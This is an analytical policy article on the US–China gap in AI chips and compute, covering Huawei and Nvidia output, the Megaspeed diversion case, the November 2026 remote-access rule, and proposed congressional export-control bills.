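Both companies sell several kinds of chip, so the exact answer differs slightly. Epoch AI's full report converts each kind into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's production comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, about 26 times as much. At one-seventh of the performance per chip, Huawei would have to make 42 million chips a year to match Nvidia's 6 million.

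Estimates of the gap between individual chips depend on what the analyst measures. In an earlier article, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI found only a threefold gap between the leading chips. Epoch AI also assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 will cost half as much as a B300, which cuts the gap in performance per dollar to 3.4 times. The two chips may offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more than raw computing power for running models.

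Even at a good price, Huawei's AI chips do not help customers who cannot get them. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its total output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026) reported that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad. This fits the 2025 article's claim that China was unable to export them on a large scale.

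In that article, Amodei and Pottinger also quoted the head of ASML, who said the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind in making high-end chips. That claim looks less secure. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three or four years until at least 2030. The ASML figure concerns manufacturing ability, while Epoch's concerns chip performance, which is closer to what AI developers need.

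Data centres show a similar gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate may be too high, because it relies on Huawei's own figures for its chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the main chip there, the Ascend 910C, to be 60 percent as good as an H100, while the Epoch AI calculation uses 76 percent.

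Chinese firms also use American chips, so Horinger is only part of China's compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is about five times the power capacity of the Horinger buildings.

Legal sales could have added much more. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. He also said Chinese companies could get around the ban on using H200s abroad by keeping them at home and sending Huawei chips to foreign data centres. Actual sales have been far smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 2026, which would be only 240,000 chips even at $10,000 each.

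### Why Chinese models stay close

If compute were all that mattered, Chinese models would be much further behind than they are. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Pottinger treats this as a claim about China's chip industry. Huang had also used the phrase about chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The figures above refute the claim about chipmaking but not the broader one about AI, although "nanoseconds" is an obvious exaggeration.

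One explanation is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without its developers paying for all the compute that went into the original. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) attributes China's closeness to three American sources: distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips. Parekh estimates that the American lead was three to six months until November 2026, when the US government and AI companies moved against all three. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lead could now grow to nine months.

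Distillation weakens the case for chip controls because it lets Chinese companies benefit from American compute without importing chips. But distillation is better for following a leader than for overtaking one, and Pottinger argues that the chip shortage stops China from overtaking the United States. In his 2026 testimony, he also asked Congress to stop China from illicitly exploiting American AI technology, a request broad enough to cover distillation.

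Chinese developers have also learned to work with domestic chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Brookings notes that Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that chip scarcity pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods.

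These examples show that China can build and run good models without new American chips, but not that it has enough chips to do so on the American scale. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint.

### What stricter controls could change

Rhodium Group estimates how much policy could change the gap in compute between the United States and China. In its strict scenario, the United States withdraws the H200 licences and effectively stops smuggling and remote access. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have installed than Chinese firms could use from all sources.

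| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |
| Transactional approach | 7x | 5x | 3x |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. Rhodium does not say how much of the increase comes from stopping H200 sales, and it considers action against smuggling and unregulated remote access necessary under either policy. It thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two. A twelvefold lead in 2027 would matter most if AI gains begin to compound around then, as Amodei and Pottinger expect.

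By 2030, the size of the US lead depends more on China's own chip production. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leaves the same fivefold gap as the transactional approach with slow growth. If a ban on sales leads Chinese chipmakers to expand faster, as Pottinger's critics predict, the United States could give up the revenue and still end the decade with no larger a lead than if it had allowed the sales.

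## Closing the routes around the controls

Rhodium's strict scenario assumes that Washington can stop smuggling and unregulated renting of chips, which it has not yet managed to do. In his January 2026 testimony, Pottinger asked Congress to close the loopholes that let China "make, buy, or rent" computing power. He gave this request one sentence and went into detail only on chipmaking equipment. Most of the specific measures have come from BIS, members of Congress and other analysts.

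### Buying

Since January 2026, Chinese companies have been able to buy H200s under licence. Pottinger wants Congress to end these sales and set "durable guardrails" so that the policy cannot return. Congress had not done so by early December, and the sales had stopped only because Nvidia paused its shipments.

Chinese buyers can also get chips through shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and hide the real buyer, or through smugglers, who hide where the chips are going. The 2023 rules required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever it operated. According to Wise (2026) of the law firm Crowell & Moring, this requirement became unclear when the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from Biden's last days in office. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied. Quartz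 (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

Pottinger argued in January 2024, when discussing American investment in China rather than chip exports, that the government should restrict whole sectors instead of listing companies one at a time. His example was a Treasury Department blacklist of companies tied to China's military. The first Trump administration had listed 44 companies and 1,108 subsidiaries. The Biden administration treated subsidiaries more narrowly, which removed over a thousand of them, and had added no companies since December 2021. Pottinger said that investigating companies one by one takes a lot of staff time, and that Beijing's crackdown on due-diligence firms had made ownership harder to trace.

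The reasoning applies equally to chips, and BIS had already accepted much of it in 2022, when it wrote rules for all of China. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, to keep listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Pottinger had recommended much the same in 2023. The following month Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and in November Washington suspended the BIS rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Pottinger's theory of constrainment predicts this kind of result, because the United States still depended on China for something it could not quickly replace.

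### Megaspeed

Even a rule that covers all of China must define which companies count as Chinese. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, took advantage of how that line was drawn.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts Megaspeed's history, drawing largely on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies abroad, Megaspeed's ownership passed from one executive's holding company to a new company in Singapore. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

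Megaspeed then won a large commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, and raised billions of dollars. It spent billions on AI chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singapore company.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) published a timeline in a joint statement. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

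On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not say that diversion occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

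The investigation, the "no sell" listing and the Entity Listing are established. The claims that Megaspeed was a front for Chinese owners and that it sent chips to China remain allegations. Its work for Alibaba does not settle either claim, because a Chinese customer can rent chips that stay in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia says it did not know of any diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to any customer that was doing so. He accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

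McGuire thinks the hearings pointed to "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, whether or not the company knew. He says Huang did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could show what officials told the company and when.

Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. McGuire suggests that one of those customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Aivres can buy them without a licence.

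The case supports Pottinger's doubts about lists. BIS listed the company roughly two years after opening an investigation, although the criminal inquiry may have been one reason it waited. But the rule he prefers, which would cover all Chinese companies, can also fail when a company changes its registered owner.

Prosecutions can also deter smugglers. According to the joint statement, prosecutors under the second Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone, and said Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it. BIS has few officers abroad to inspect buyers, so it relies heavily on companies that profit from the sales to report suspicious customers.

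### Renting

A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet, and train a model there. Until November 2026, such a rental could be legal even if the same company could not have bought the chips. In his testimony, Pottinger asked Congress to close this route but did not propose a method.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Its stated aim, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

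The first part covers data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the calculation is:

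12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is low compared with the largest AI sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about a hundred times as much capacity. BIS adds together the compute of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster among several buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

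The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the first part, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still cannot freely rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

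The new requirement would have made Megaspeed's strategy much harder. A sale to a Singapore company now needs a licence regardless of who owns the company, unless it is headquartered in the United States. Aivres would need a licence to send chips there. BIS can now stop the shipment without proving that the buyer is secretly Chinese.

Several gaps remain:

- Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
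- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. These systems can use many of the same chips as other AI work, so officials will have to check what customers actually run.
- A Chinese company could rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. This would be a poor way to train one very large model, because the chips could not work closely together, but it could be enough to run finished models for many users.
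- The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers, and those customers can hide behind shell companies as well.

BIS will also have many more applications to review. If it lacks the staff to process them quickly, honest buyers in the five countries will wait longer for their chips. If it approves applications without much checking, the requirement will achieve little.

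Huang argues that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Delays could lead Malaysian or Brazilian customers to look for other suppliers, and American companies would lose those sales. For now, Huawei is unlikely to win many of these orders because it has put off selling its AI chips abroad to meet demand at home. The risk will grow if China produces more chips.

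The rule also allows Washington to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Stan lists import restrictions, further licence requirements and Entity Listings among the possible penalties. Such threats may persuade governments to inspect data centres, but they could damage relations with countries whose help American investigators need, as the inspection in Singapore shows.

### Making

China can order AI chips from factories abroad or make them in its own factories, which need imported machines. In 2026 Pottinger told Congress that Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell lithography machines to China and service equipment in Chinese factories in ways that American companies could not. He asked the United States to expand its controls and push its allies to "level up".

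A sales ban affects only Chinese companies' future purchases, while a servicing ban would also affect the machines they stockpiled before the controls began.

The main dispute is over ASML's immersion DUV machines, which print finer circuits by placing a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon. McGuire calls them the most sophisticated chipmaking tools that China can still buy. In 2023, Pottinger asked the Netherlands to stop selling DUV machines to China. His complaint three years later shows that the allies were still far from the policy he wanted.

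CoCom's history helps explain why. Its members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, and each government enforced the rules on its own companies. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, but the sales became a public scandal only in 1987. Both allies faced a direct Soviet military threat and traded relatively little with Moscow. China is a much larger customer, and the Netherlands does not face a comparable military threat from it.

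Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to block sales of foreign chipmaking machines to China, because many of them contain American technology. This would be faster than diplomacy, but it would give ASML and its Japanese competitors a reason to replace American parts. Allied governments might also be less willing to share intelligence about buyers or enforce the rules. Pottinger's plan requires their cooperation for years, so agreement would be much better than coercion, but waiting for it gives China time to buy more machines.

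Beijing can also put pressure on these governments, since controls on rare earths would affect European and Japanese manufacturers as much as American ones. A common policy would spread the harm from retaliation, but each government has a reason to let the others move first.

China can get advanced chips without these machines by using foreign factories. A Chinese designer can set up a company in another country and have it order chips from TSMC or Samsung. The Biden administration tried to prevent this by requiring factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise. McGuire says officials had not been fully enforcing these restrictions. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Pottinger's 2026 testimony does not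 specifically mention this problem, but his request to close the loopholes for making chips covers it.

### Writing the controls into law

BIS can reverse most of these measures as easily as the government reversed its halt on H20 sales in 2025. Pottinger therefore wants Congress to write limits into law, and members have proposed several bills that would do so.

Pottinger backed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, which would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included the act in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December 2025. BIS adopted a similar principle a month later, when it barred H200 exports that delay American orders. The act would not have banned sales to China, so it was weaker than what Pottinger asked for in January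 2026.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, according to McGuire. As introduced, it would also have given Congress 30 days to review and possibly block AI chip licences, as it can with arms sales. The Blackwell ban would prevent the government from loosening the rules further, but would not by itself stop the H200 sales that Pottinger wants to end.

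The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. McGuire says it would ban exports of all ASML's immersion DUV machines to China. Of the four bills, it comes closest to Pottinger's call for allies to level up, but it would have Congress set a limit on Dutch exports that the Dutch government has not accepted.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report signs of diversion. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Such checks could have helped to show how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China. They would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because those chips stay where their owners said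 they would be.

Pottinger did not name any of these bills in his January 2026 testimony. FDD Action, a lobbying organisation affiliated with FDD, takes its own positions on legislation, so its support for a bill is not an endorsement by Pottinger.

Congress often adds such measures to the defence bill because it passes one every year. By October 2026, the House had passed its version of the 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 5 December, McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass three measures to strengthen export controls by the end of the year, including the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts.
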